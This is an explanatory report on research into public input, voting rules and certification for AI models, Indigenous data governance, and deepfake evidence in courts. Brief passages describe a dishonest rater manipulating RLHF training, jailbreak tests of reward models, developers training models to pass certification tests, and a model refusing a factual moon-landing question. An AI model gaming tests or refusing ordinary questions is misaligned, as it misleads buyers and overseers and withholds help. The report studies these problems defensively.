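A hospital that already used a chatbot could get closer by randomly varying its tone and having clinicians review the conversations promptly. The chatbot's errors would then occur at random in both warm and plain conversations, and researchers could compare how many patients in each group were ready to act on an error before a clinician stepped in. If 2 per cent of 10,000 conversations contained an error, there would be about 100 errors in each tone, enough for a roughly 70 per cent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance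 from 16 to 31 per cent. At ten minutes per conversation, the review would take a clinician about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year, which would be hard to fit into a Catalyst grant.

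## Economic theory: voting on model behaviour and certifying models

Two of CIFAR's eight projects use economic theory to study how people who disagree should choose a chatbot's behaviour, and what evidence a hospital should demand before buying one. Experiments can show how people respond to a chatbot, but they can't answer these questions. Theorists make assumptions about what people want and know, propose a rule, and prove what will happen under it. The proof remains valid when new models appear, but it applies only where its assumptions are true.

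### How ratings become votes

Chatbot developers already combine many people's preferences, though they rarely think of it as voting. When they train a model on people's choices between two answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use the choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B, where s is an answer's score, is:

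e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

If A scores one point more than B, a rater should pick A 73 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that all raters share the same scores and treats any disagreement as noise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the disagreement is real, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Under this voting rule, a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

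They gave the example of a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US scheme for students from poorer families. Suppose 80 of 100 students each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants, and the other 20 each gain 30. Including the information gives a net gain of 520 units, but 80 per cent of the ratings favour leaving it out, so training removes it.

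Borda count also has the odd property that adding a losing answer can change which answer wins. Suppose three raters rank a short answer (A) first, one with a warning (B) second, and a long-winded version of B (C) last. Two other raters rank B first, C second and A last. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. With C included, A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 7, so B comes first, although all five raters think C is worse than B. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that near-duplicates like B and C are probably common among a chatbot's possible answers. The result of training can therefore depend on which answers the developer happened to show the raters.

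For many questions this does not matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit if people disagree to the same extent about every answer. The ranking can be wrong when a few people care far more than the rest. Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal this because they don't record how strongly each person prefers an answer, and the researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such data. However, they warned that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

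They also tested a partial remedy on a public set of ratings. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. An ordinary reward model trained on all of them scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. When the researchers instead trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the bottom of its range, the figure fell to 13 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. These results are for reward models, not finished chatbots.

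### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Replacing Borda count with a better rule is harder than it sounds. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He set four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
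- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order those two.

Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which the group's ranking always follows one person's preferences. Borda count breaks the last condition, as the case of the long-winded answer showed. Most practical voting rules break it too, but in different ways, so they can disagree about the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

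| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under Borda count with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Under instant-runoff voting, C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. B wins under ranked pairs, which compares the options head to head. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and ranked pairs resolves this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, the one for A over B. A developer's choice of aggregation rule may therefore determine the result, even if nobody has misread the public's preferences.

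A second theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, covers rules that choose a single winner without using chance. If three or more options can win and no one is a dictator, then in some situations someone can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Suppose three raters mark an answer out of ten and the developer takes the average. Two of them give it 6. The third thinks it deserves 3, which would make the average 5, but by giving it 0 she can lower the average to 4, closer to the mark she wants. If the developer uses the median instead, giving 0 doesn't help her, because the middle mark is 6 either way.

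The theorem does not apply to the median when preferences are restricted so that everyone has one ideal mark and prefers results closer to it. This restriction is plausible for a question like how formal a chatbot should be, but not for a choice between three policies on medical advice that have no natural order.

*EGGROLL-IPO*, a proposal for training a model on the preferences of a whole population, instead chooses among answers at random, using a maximal lottery. This rule gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat them in a majority vote. For the 23 voters, it would choose A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Conitzer and colleagues think that varying the answer may be fair on controversial questions, since any one answer leaves something out. But a lottery would be a poor way to decide whether a chatbot should explain how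 to make a poison.

### Votes that cost credits

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, which do not show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Clemens Possnig, Elliot Creager and Rohit Lamba want to include this information. According to Davidson, they will use techniques such as quadratic voting to design protocols through which communities can steer a model's behaviour. The project description states this aim but does not specify a voting rule.

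In quadratic voting, n votes on an issue cost n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. If two people spend 1 credit each on option A and a third spends 9 credits on option B, B wins by three votes to two because the third person cared enough to spend more credits.

Squaring makes each extra vote cost more than the last. The first costs 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more. A voter who stops when the next vote is no longer worth its price will buy votes roughly in proportion to how much she cares. If every vote cost 1 credit, anyone who thought a vote worth slightly more than that would keep buying, and the people with the most to spend would decide the outcome. In the Pell Grants case, 80 well-off students who spent 1 credit each would cast 80 votes against the information. If the 20 poorer students spent 25 credits each, they would cast 100 votes for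 it and win.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, analysed a choice between two options in which people buy votes with money. They showed that, under their assumptions, the rule approaches the most beneficial outcome as the number of voters grows. The usual explanation for charging the square of the number of votes assumes that every voter has the same chance of changing the result with one more vote. They found that this is not true in their model, although their conclusion still holds.

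*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving everyone the same number of credits to spend on votes across several issues. Selling votes on a chatbot's behaviour for money would favour the rich. The paper cites the lack of a spending limit in the original version of quadratic voting as one reason it has rarely been used in practice. Voting on an issue uses the square of the number of votes in credits, so a person with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 on each of four. But credits measure how much someone cares about one issue compared with others, not how much they care compared with other people, so someone who would hardly notice any of the changes has as many credits as someone whose job depends on one of them.

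Collusion is the main weakness of quadratic voting. One person who spends 9 credits gets 3 votes, but nine people who spend 1 credit each get 9 votes between them. If k people share C credits equally, they get √(kC) votes in total, so a group gets more votes by dividing its credits among more people. Someone who feels strongly could pay eight indifferent friends to cast a vote each, or open eight fake accounts. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of how AI agents and blockchains might work together, cites research showing that quadratic voting is less resistant to bribery than a system where each vote costs the same. It adds that fake accounts become a more serious problem when AI agents can create them cheaply.

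Using a rule like this therefore requires knowing who the voters are. A hospital that let its staff vote on a chatbot's behaviour could check names against the payroll and keep the votes secret, so that a briber could not check how anyone had voted. A developer with hundreds of millions of users and free accounts would find both difficult. Possnig and his colleagues write of empowering communities, and their work may be more useful to an organisation with a membership list than to the general public.

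### Training that resists manipulation

Other theorists have built the defence into the training itself. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proved that one dishonest rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, the rater exaggerates a preference about something nobody cares about, himself included. Suppose the answers he favours for political reasons also happen to use bullet points. If the other raters don't care about layout, he can push the model towards his politics by pretending to care strongly about bullet points.

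The obvious remedy is a method that never rewards lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, by the same logic as Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, whatever everyone else wants. With k raters, the method delivers in the worst case at most 1/k of the benefit of the best possible model, so with ten raters, nine-tenths of the benefit could be lost.

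They therefore settled for a method that leaves raters little to gain by lying. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimate that fits the data. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as the number of ratings grows, halving when each person gives four times as many.

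However, one part of the bound on the method's error grows with the number of raters. If that number doubles, each person has to supply four times as many ratings to keep this part constant, so the total rises eightfold. The bound covers the worst case, so a real system might need far fewer ratings.

The proofs also assume that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, such as politeness and length, and that the developer can change the average level of each feature without affecting the others. The second assumption is doubtful for language, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. The developer must also know which ratings came from which person, but standard RLHF pools ratings anonymously.

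Paying raters to be honest could avoid some of these limits. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) uses payments to combine the outputs of several models whose owners want different things, much as an auction combines bids. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoided payments because they are often impractical. Charging citizens to influence a chatbot through a public consultation would also be hard to defend.

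### A public constitution for a chatbot

The best-documented trial of public input used a much simpler vote. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people submit statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not implement, which left 275 statements.

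Polis sorted the voters into two groups, putting people with similar opinions together. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, and kept those scoring above about 0.72. A statement backed by 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller would score 0.57 and be dropped. If the larger group were twice the size of the smaller, more than 80 per cent of all voters would have backed that statement.

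*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly true, because the scoring gives the smaller group something close to a veto. But there were only two groups, and a minority of 3 per cent spread across both could not have blocked anything. The votes also did not record how much people cared. In the Pell Grant example, if Polis had put the low-income students in a group of their own, they could have blocked a rule against the information, but they could not have won a rule in favour of it while most of the other group disagreed.

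The researchers turned the chosen statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge answers during its training. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's and one with Anthropic's.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
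| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo scores, which are also used in chess, convert wins in head-to-head comparisons into points. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer Anthropic's version about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues called this difference only just statistically significant. Their table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the meaning of the scores, but they describe it as harmlessness in the text.

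The clearest benefit was in a test of bias, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The model with the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability, which only the public's principles mentioned. It also behaved differently on disputed questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are sure that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But it more often declined to give political opinions, and its answers matched those of Americans of every political leaning less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

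These results show that a developer can ask the public for principles and train a model on them with little or no loss of ability. They don't show that public participation caused the fall in bias, because the model would have come out the same if Anthropic's staff had written the same principles about impartiality and disability. The public contributed the choice of principles, about half of which had no counterpart in Anthropic's list.

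The trial also avoided the problems that the theorems describe. Participants had little reason to lie, and the researchers kept only statements on which both groups largely agreed. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as honesty and kindness when a patient asks how long she has to live. They also did not directly measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. Without a way to check, a community could win a vote under Possnig's rules and see little change in the chatbot.

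Most of this theory assumes that people have settled preferences to report. Conitzer and colleagues doubt this, citing an experiment in which people became indecisive when their answers would affect who received a kidney. Even a few changes of mind can alter the result of a close vote. If 100 people approve a rule by 55 votes to 45, and each has a 10 per cent chance of answering differently next month, a second vote then would fail to produce a majority for the rule about one time in eight. Chatbots can also change opinions, as the persuasion experiments showed, so if a community votes on a chatbot after using it for a year, the chatbot may have influenced the votes.

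### Why buyers need certificates

Voting can help a community choose how a model should behave, but a clinic buying a finished product needs to know how well it works. Jesse Perla, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Serena Wang are studying how certificates could provide this information. Davidson reports the project's view that current regulation deals with technical malfunctions but has no framework for certifying an AI for a particular professional role.

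The economic case for certificates goes back to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, where sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose a good medical chatbot costs its developer C$80,000 to supply and is worth C$100,000 to a clinic, while a bad one costs C$20,000 and is worth C$30,000. If half of the chatbots are good and clinics can't tell which, they will pay no more than the average value, C$65,000. Developers of good chatbots would lose money at that price, so they would withdraw. Only bad chatbots would remain, even though clinics would have paid enough for good ones to cover their cost.

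A certificate can fix this market, but only if it is much harder for bad developers to get. A certified developer can charge C$100,000. A good developer will seek certification if it costs less than C$20,000, the profit at stake. A bad developer who got the certificate could charge C$70,000 more than before, so certification must cost bad developers more than that or be impossible for them. If anyone could get the certificate for C$10,000 worth of paperwork, bad developers would get it too, and it would not help buyers tell them from good ones.

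In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) identify two common ways certificates fail. A company may display a certificate without doing what it requires, or may meet every requirement without achieving the programme's goal. A clinic's supplier might file the required safety plan and then ignore it, or follow a plan that does nothing to prevent bad advice.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that certifiers may be incompetent or influenced by the companies they certify, and gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual checks more than 1,000 times. Oversight and openness about methods would help, but a certifier paid by developers will always have a reason to be lenient. The paper also notes that certifying a company is of limited use if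 many users modify its AI agents before running them.

A certificate can also change who has power in a market. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models platforms that want to shut out AI agents acting for their users, as a travel site might block an agent that compares its prices with rivals'. In the model, certification stops platforms from excluding agents arbitrarily. Developers would then have a commercial reason to seek certificates even if users never looked at them, and platforms would have a reason to lobby for tests that few agents could pass.

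### Testing for economic rationality

Perla's team plans to include economic rationality in its certificates. Economists call an agent rational if it has consistent preferences and chooses whatever best satisfies them. Leyton-Brown has already helped build a test of this, described in *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024). *STEER* divides rationality into 64 elements, from arithmetic to auction design, and includes multiple-choice questions for 49 of them. One element is ignoring sunk costs, which means giving up a failing project however much one has already spent on it. Another is best response, which means choosing the move that gives the best result given what an opponent has done. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the 24,500 questions from templates. People checked a tenth of them and judged 98.5 per cent of those valid.

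The best of the 14 models tested, also GPT-4 Turbo, answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly. By the researchers' measure, that was only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. It did well on basic mathematics and logic but no better than chance on the hardest questions about strategy. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat guessing. Asking a model to explain its reasoning helped, sometimes a great deal. These models are long out of date, and the researchers regarded the scores as lower bounds because better prompts might raise them. They did not test people, so the scores don't show whether a model was more or less rational than the professional it might replace.

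GPT-4 Turbo was worst at choosing the option with the highest expected value when the options were medical treatments, a result that matters more for certification than the ranking. Raman and colleagues suspected that its developer had trained it to treat medicine as a sensitive subject. Whatever the cause, a hospital would have learned little from a certificate based on questions about investments, which supports Perla's plan to certify models for one role at a time.

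Some of the "correct" answers would be bad professional advice. Raman and colleagues usually assumed that a rational person is indifferent to risk, so that each question would have a single answer. A retired client, for example, might have to choose between C$100,000 for certain and a coin toss for C$210,000 or nothing. The coin toss is worth C$105,000 on average, so it is the right choice under that assumption, but few good financial advisers would recommend it. The researchers said they chose the assumption for simplicity, not because it suits every situation.

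Another test avoids the difficulty by checking only whether a model's choices are consistent. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a model divides 100 points between two accounts that convert points into money at different rates, knowing that it will receive the money in one account, chosen at random. Suppose a point is worth $2 in account X and $1 in account Y, and the model chooses $40 in X and $80 in Y. The rates then switch, and it chooses $80 in X and $40 in Y. Each time, it could have had the other combination for only 80 points, so its choices imply that it prefers each combination to the other. No attitude to risk can justify both choices, but a cautious model and a bold one can both pass if each is consistent.

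Dealing with other people requires more than consistency, so Perla's team will also use behavioural game theory. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to pick at random will choose 33, and someone who expects them to choose 33 will choose 22. If everyone reasons perfectly, they will all choose 0, but a player who picks 0 against ordinary people will usually lose. A model that negotiates for a client therefore has to estimate how many steps ahead the other side is thinking.

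*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in about 3,200 trials each against opponents with ten levels of reasoning. Another benchmark, *STEER-ME* (2025), focuses on microeconomics, the study of how individuals and firms make choices.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model is safe, because these tests do not assess the model's aims. A model that recommended unnecessary scans to maximise a clinic's income could be completely rational, and its rationality would make it better at maximising that income. A certificate for a professional role also needs to cover the profession's duties, which lawyers and doctors know more about than economists do.

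### Training to the test and Canada's certificate

Once money depends on a test, developers will train their models to pass it. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers could use STEER for fine-tuning, a last round of training on selected examples. This is a good way to improve a model, but the questions used in training can no longer test it reliably. The questions come from templates, which a model could learn to recognise without learning to reason. If it then scored 95 per cent on published questions and 62 per cent on new ones, the lower figure would be closer to its real ability.

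Training to the test can also take effort away from whatever the test omits. Suppose a developer spends 50 days of engineering time on the accuracy of a chatbot's medical advice and 50 on teaching it when to call a nurse. If certification tests only accuracy, the developer may move 30 days from the second task to the first, and the certified chatbot could be more dangerous than the previous version.

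Certifiers can keep their questions secret and keep replacing them, although this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are fair. They can also test whole jobs. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark developed with more than 250 industry experts, contains over 1,000 tasks from 55 fields of non-physical work and continues to add more. When it appeared in June, AI agents fully completed less than 1 per cent of its hardest tasks on average. Long, realistic tasks are harder to pass by memorising patterns, but they are expensive to write and mark, and a certifier would need enough of them for every profession.

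Canada may soon have to make these choices, because the government promised a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme in its national strategy of June 2026. Certification could become less reliable if developers learn to pass the tests. Suppose 20 of 100 chatbots on the market are unsafe, and a test passes 95 per cent of the safe ones and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. Of the 80 chatbots that pass, 4 are unsafe, so choosing a certified chatbot cuts a buyer's risk of getting an unsafe one from 20 to 5 per cent. If training to the test raises the pass rate of unsafe chatbots to 80 per cent, 92 pass, of which 16 are unsafe, and the buyer's risk rises to 17 per cent.

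Buyers could then be worse off than with no certificate. If clinics had previously run their own trials and caught half of the unsafe products, 10 would have slipped through. If they trusted the certificate and stopped their trials, 16 would. The government also wants certification to help widen AI adoption, so it may be tempted to judge the programme by how many businesses buy certified products. A better measure would be how often certified products cause harm compared with uncertified ones used for the same job.

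Perla's team could help by working out how hard a test has to be, what penalty would deter cheating, and whether developers, buyers or the government should pay the certifier. Such results usually assume that the regulator can verify what it certifies, which is a large assumption for frontier models because their developers don't fully understand them and often update them. If a developer replaces its model every month and a thorough test takes six weeks, every certificate will describe a model that is no longer on sale. Cihon and colleagues recommend putting more weight on criteria that last, such as ethics training for developers, and revising the technical ones as the technology changes. A regulator can verify that staff have attended a course, but attendance gives a clinic much less evidence than a technical test would about whether the chatbot's advice is sound.

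## Research with communities, institutions and courts

Two of CIFAR's eight projects and both of its Solution Networks gather evidence in particular settings: Indigenous communities, institutions with their own rules, courts, and groups of Nigerian Pidgin speakers. Economists, by contrast, can design a vote or a certificate for communities in general. Researchers who work in particular settings can find problems that nobody in a laboratory would have thought to test for, but their findings may not hold elsewhere.

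### Whether AI safety is a commons

Victoria Lemieux and her partners propose to treat AI safety as a "common-pool resource", a term from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Under the definition in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is difficult to keep people from using such a resource, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others. Fish in a bay are the standard example. Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation districts and mountain pastures, and found many that their users had governed successfully for centuries.

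She identified eight principles that lasting arrangements tend to share, which *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists. The examples below are invented.

| Principle | In a fishery | In a community whose clinic uses a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only boats from the bay may fish | The rules name the members and records they cover |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The season follows the local spawning run | The chatbot may not discuss ceremonies |
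| A say for those affected | Fishers vote on the season | Patients can propose changes |
| Accountable monitors | The warden answers to the fishers | The auditor answers to the community, not the supplier |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then a fine, then a ban | A warning, then suspension, then loss of the contract |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel meets at the dock | Elders and nurses hear complaints |
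| Outside respect for self-government | The state upholds the local rules | The health authority accepts a refusal |
| Nested layers | Each bay sends a delegate to a coastal council | Several communities share an auditor |

AI safety is what economists call a public good, because it is hard to withhold and nobody uses it up. If a developer stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice about doses, a patient in Kamloops can benefit without leaving less safety for a patient in Halifax. Too few people usually pay for a public good, whereas the usual problem with a common-pool resource such as a fishery is overuse. Public trust in AI is closer to a common-pool resource, because every developer draws on it and a scandal at one leaves less for the rest.

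Ostrom's principles may still be useful. She and Charlotte Hess later applied her approach to shared knowledge, which isn't used up either, and other researchers have used it to study Wikipedia, according to *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019). The mismatch matters more for what a community's rules can achieve. Fishers who agree to catch less will have more fish next year, but a community's rules for AI do not change a model whose developer ignores them. The community can control the data it holds and the systems its clinics and schools buy, so Lemieux's project is more likely to make those safer than to make frontier models safer.

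### The Great Law and control over data

The team will combine Ostrom's theory with the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace, which united the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca nations. Under the Great Law, clan mothers select and can remove the chiefs who sit on the Grand Council. The council decides by consensus. The Mohawk and Seneca consider a matter first, then the Oneida and Cayuga, and the Onondaga confirm the decision or send it back.

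A community could adapt these rules to a proposal for a clinic chatbot. Elders, patients and staff might discuss it in turn, and whoever appointed the reviewers could dismiss them. Approval would require consensus, so a majority of 55 to 45 would not be enough. Consensus protects a minority better than the voting rules that economists study, but decisions take longer. Davidson also mentions "seven-generation stewardship", the principle of considering how a decision will affect distant descendants. It suits genetic data particularly well, since a person's DNA reveals something about grandchildren who cannot yet consent.

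Using the Haudenosaunee Great Law elsewhere could conflict with Ostrom's principle that rules should fit local conditions. The Haudenosaunee come from the region around Lake Ontario. Team member Robin Billy belongs to the Secwepemc Nation, which is about 3,000 kilometres to the west and has its own laws. Davidson does not say which communities will take part, but the team plans to create its model with them, so a host community could presumably keep the parts of the Great Law that suit it and replace the rest.

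The project also aims to protect Indigenous data sovereignty. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* defines this as Indigenous peoples' inherent right to decide who may collect, own, look after and use data about them and their lands, knowledge and cultures. In Canada, the best-known statement of this right is OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). According to ChinookX Technologies' *Likhsilyu Clan Data Sovereignty Pilot Project*, the First Nations Information Governance Centre developed these principles.

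If a university surveys diabetes in a First Nation, the community owns the results collectively under the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession). It also controls who may use them, can see them wherever they are held, and preferably keeps them on its own computers. Possession matters a great deal for AI because whoever holds a file can copy it into a model's training data.

An international group of Indigenous data specialists wrote the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two sets can conflict. For example, if any scholar can find a recording of an elder, so can any company, and UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) warns that bots gathering training data are likely to scrape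 whatever is openly available.

Some Indigenous developers already design their products with this problem in mind. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* describes a dental-care app that stores health data locally and a teaching platform co-created by Ali Lang. Lang considers community consent to the use of data the platform's foundation.

### What a living lab could test

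Lemieux's team will try out its governance model in a living lab, which is a trial in the place where people would use a system, with those people as partners in the research.

*Development of a Blockchain-Based Platform to Enable Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Mackey, Calac and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what to expect. It describes two years of work in the United States by the University of California San Diego and the Native BioData Consortium, an Indigenous-led store of genetic samples. The partners signed an agreement on everyone's rights, set up a community advisory board and held public meetings. They then asked whether they needed a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no one can secretly alter it. They decided they did, mainly because past misuse of Indigenous data made it hard to justify trusting a central keeper.

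In their prototype, community representatives decide on requests to use data, and software enforces the decision. Communities can set their own voting thresholds and withdraw permission at any time. Sensitive data stays in a separate database. After two years the team had a proof of concept but had not yet connected it to the consortium's samples. Withdrawing permission prevents further access, but it does not remove the data from an AI model already trained on it.

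Lemieux has worked on a similar question before. Blockchain@UBC's *Data Sovereignty for Indigenous Sovereignty* describes her team's plan for a data platform for First Nations in British Columbia, including a fisheries pilot in Nuu-chah-nulth territory. According to the Vancouver arts organisation 221A, the year-long project in 2018 examined whether Indigenous ways of reaching consensus could run on a blockchain, and it led to ChinookX, an Indigenous-led non-profit. The project produced a lasting organisation, but that doesn't show that the governance worked.

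To produce such evidence, the new living lab should include a request that the community wants to refuse, because a trial in which the community approved every request would show little more than that the software ran. Suppose a supplier asks for transcripts of patients' conversations to improve its chatbot, and the community says no. Researchers could record how long the decision took, whether members thought the process was fair, and whether the transcripts stayed where they were.

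### A right answer in the wrong institution

Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin's project concerns models that miss what an institution's rules require. For example, someone might ask a chatbot at a reception desk, "Is Anna Roy due here on Tuesday, and what for?" In most civil courts, the hearing list is public, so the chatbot should answer that she has a contract dispute at ten o'clock. In a clinic, it should answer that it cannot say whether she is a patient. A model that relies on wording alone will get one of these cases wrong, because the question is the same in both.

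Causal reasoning could help because it involves asking what would happen if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same. The answer should change if the clinic's questioner is Anna Roy's nurse, but not if the questioner writes in Nigerian Pidgin. A developer might build one module to identify the institution, the questioner's role and the relevant rule, and a second to work out what the rule permits. The language model would then word the reply. Davidson's summary mentions causal-reasoning modules and "agentic architectures", but it does not describe the design.

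Part of this idea appeared in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018), which separated an abstract norm from its meaning in a particular setting. The norm "Do not reveal private information" can apply in both a clinic and a court, even if an appointment counts as private in the clinic and a hearing counts as public in the court. A model can also ask for facts it lacks. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024) reports that Delphi, an early system for moral judgements, considered each case without its context, and that a successor, ClarifyDelphi, learned to ask about it.

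Researchers could measure progress with pairs of cases like Anna Roy's, in which a model should refuse one request and grant the other. They could count a pair as correct only if the model gets both cases right, so a model that refused every request would score zero instead of 50%. Other pairs could differ only in a name or dialect, and any difference in the model's decisions would be a mistake.

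Unwritten norms will be harder for a module to apply than written ones. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) distinguishes explicit norms, such as laws, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone, and suggests that implicit norms guide most social behaviour. A module could apply a privacy statute, but few clinics have a written rule on how soon to mention the bill to a grieving relative. Sociologists can learn such norms by watching staff at work, and their observations could become test cases.

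Following an institution's norms is not always right, either. If a letting agency habitually turns away tenants who speak Pidgin, a model that had learned the agency's customs perfectly would do the same. Ratto and Jin say they aim for "relational accountability", a term Davidson does not define. Such accountability would have to include some way to distinguish rules worth following from prejudices.

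### Synthetic evidence in court

Courts have strict rules about evidence, but few judges can tell whether a photograph is genuine. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* warns that one false item could lead to a wrongful conviction, and that people without lawyers may be least able to spot it. In *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* (Wilbur, 2026), the network's co-director, Maura Grossman, distinguishes two situations. In the first, both sides acknowledge that AI produced the evidence, and the court can use existing rules to ask whether the tool was reliable. In the second, one side presents a recording as real and the other denies that the event took place.

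Such cases have begun to reach the courts. A California court rejected a deepfake video of a witness in *Mendones*, but Heaton, Cleary and Navin (2026), in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, note that the fake was caught only because it used obsolete technology. People can also benefit from claiming that genuine evidence is fake, an advantage legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who is shown a genuine video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned his voice. A detector that wrongly flags genuine evidence would increase this advantage.

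The network's first benchmark measures both kinds of error. McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, in *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence* (2026), collected 720 authentic images and 785 manipulated or invented ones, covering surveillance footage, dashcam stills and ordinary photographs. Some changes affect the whole scene, such as the weather. Others affect a detail that could decide a case, such as the colour of a traffic light. The researchers tested four publicly available detectors at their usual settings:

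| Detector | Manipulated images caught | Authentic images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | 46.9% | 22.4% |
| UnivFD | 33.6% | 16.8% |
| DRCT | 23.8% | 14.1% |
| CNNSpot | 0.3% | 0.3% |

These errors would be worse in practice than they look in the table, because most photographs in court are presumably genuine. If 50 of 1,000 photographs were manipulated, D3 would catch about 23 of them and flag about 213 genuine ones, so nine in ten of its warnings would be false. D3 also did little better than chance on dashcam images and missed fakes refined by hand in Photoshop.

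General-purpose AI models make the opposite mistake. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 members of the public and four models on photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. People were right 64.8 per cent of the time overall, but no better than chance on images from the two best generators. The models never labelled a genuine photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from one of those generators. Because the test included only 200 genuine photographs, the models' true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

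Tan and colleagues found that people and models mostly made different mistakes, but the four models tended to make the same ones. A judge would therefore learn little from consulting a second chatbot. Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers, AI screening and provenance records, which document where a file came from. Grossman is more cautious about provenance, because people can remove watermarks from fakes or add them to genuine files, and a universal standard for cameras would take years.

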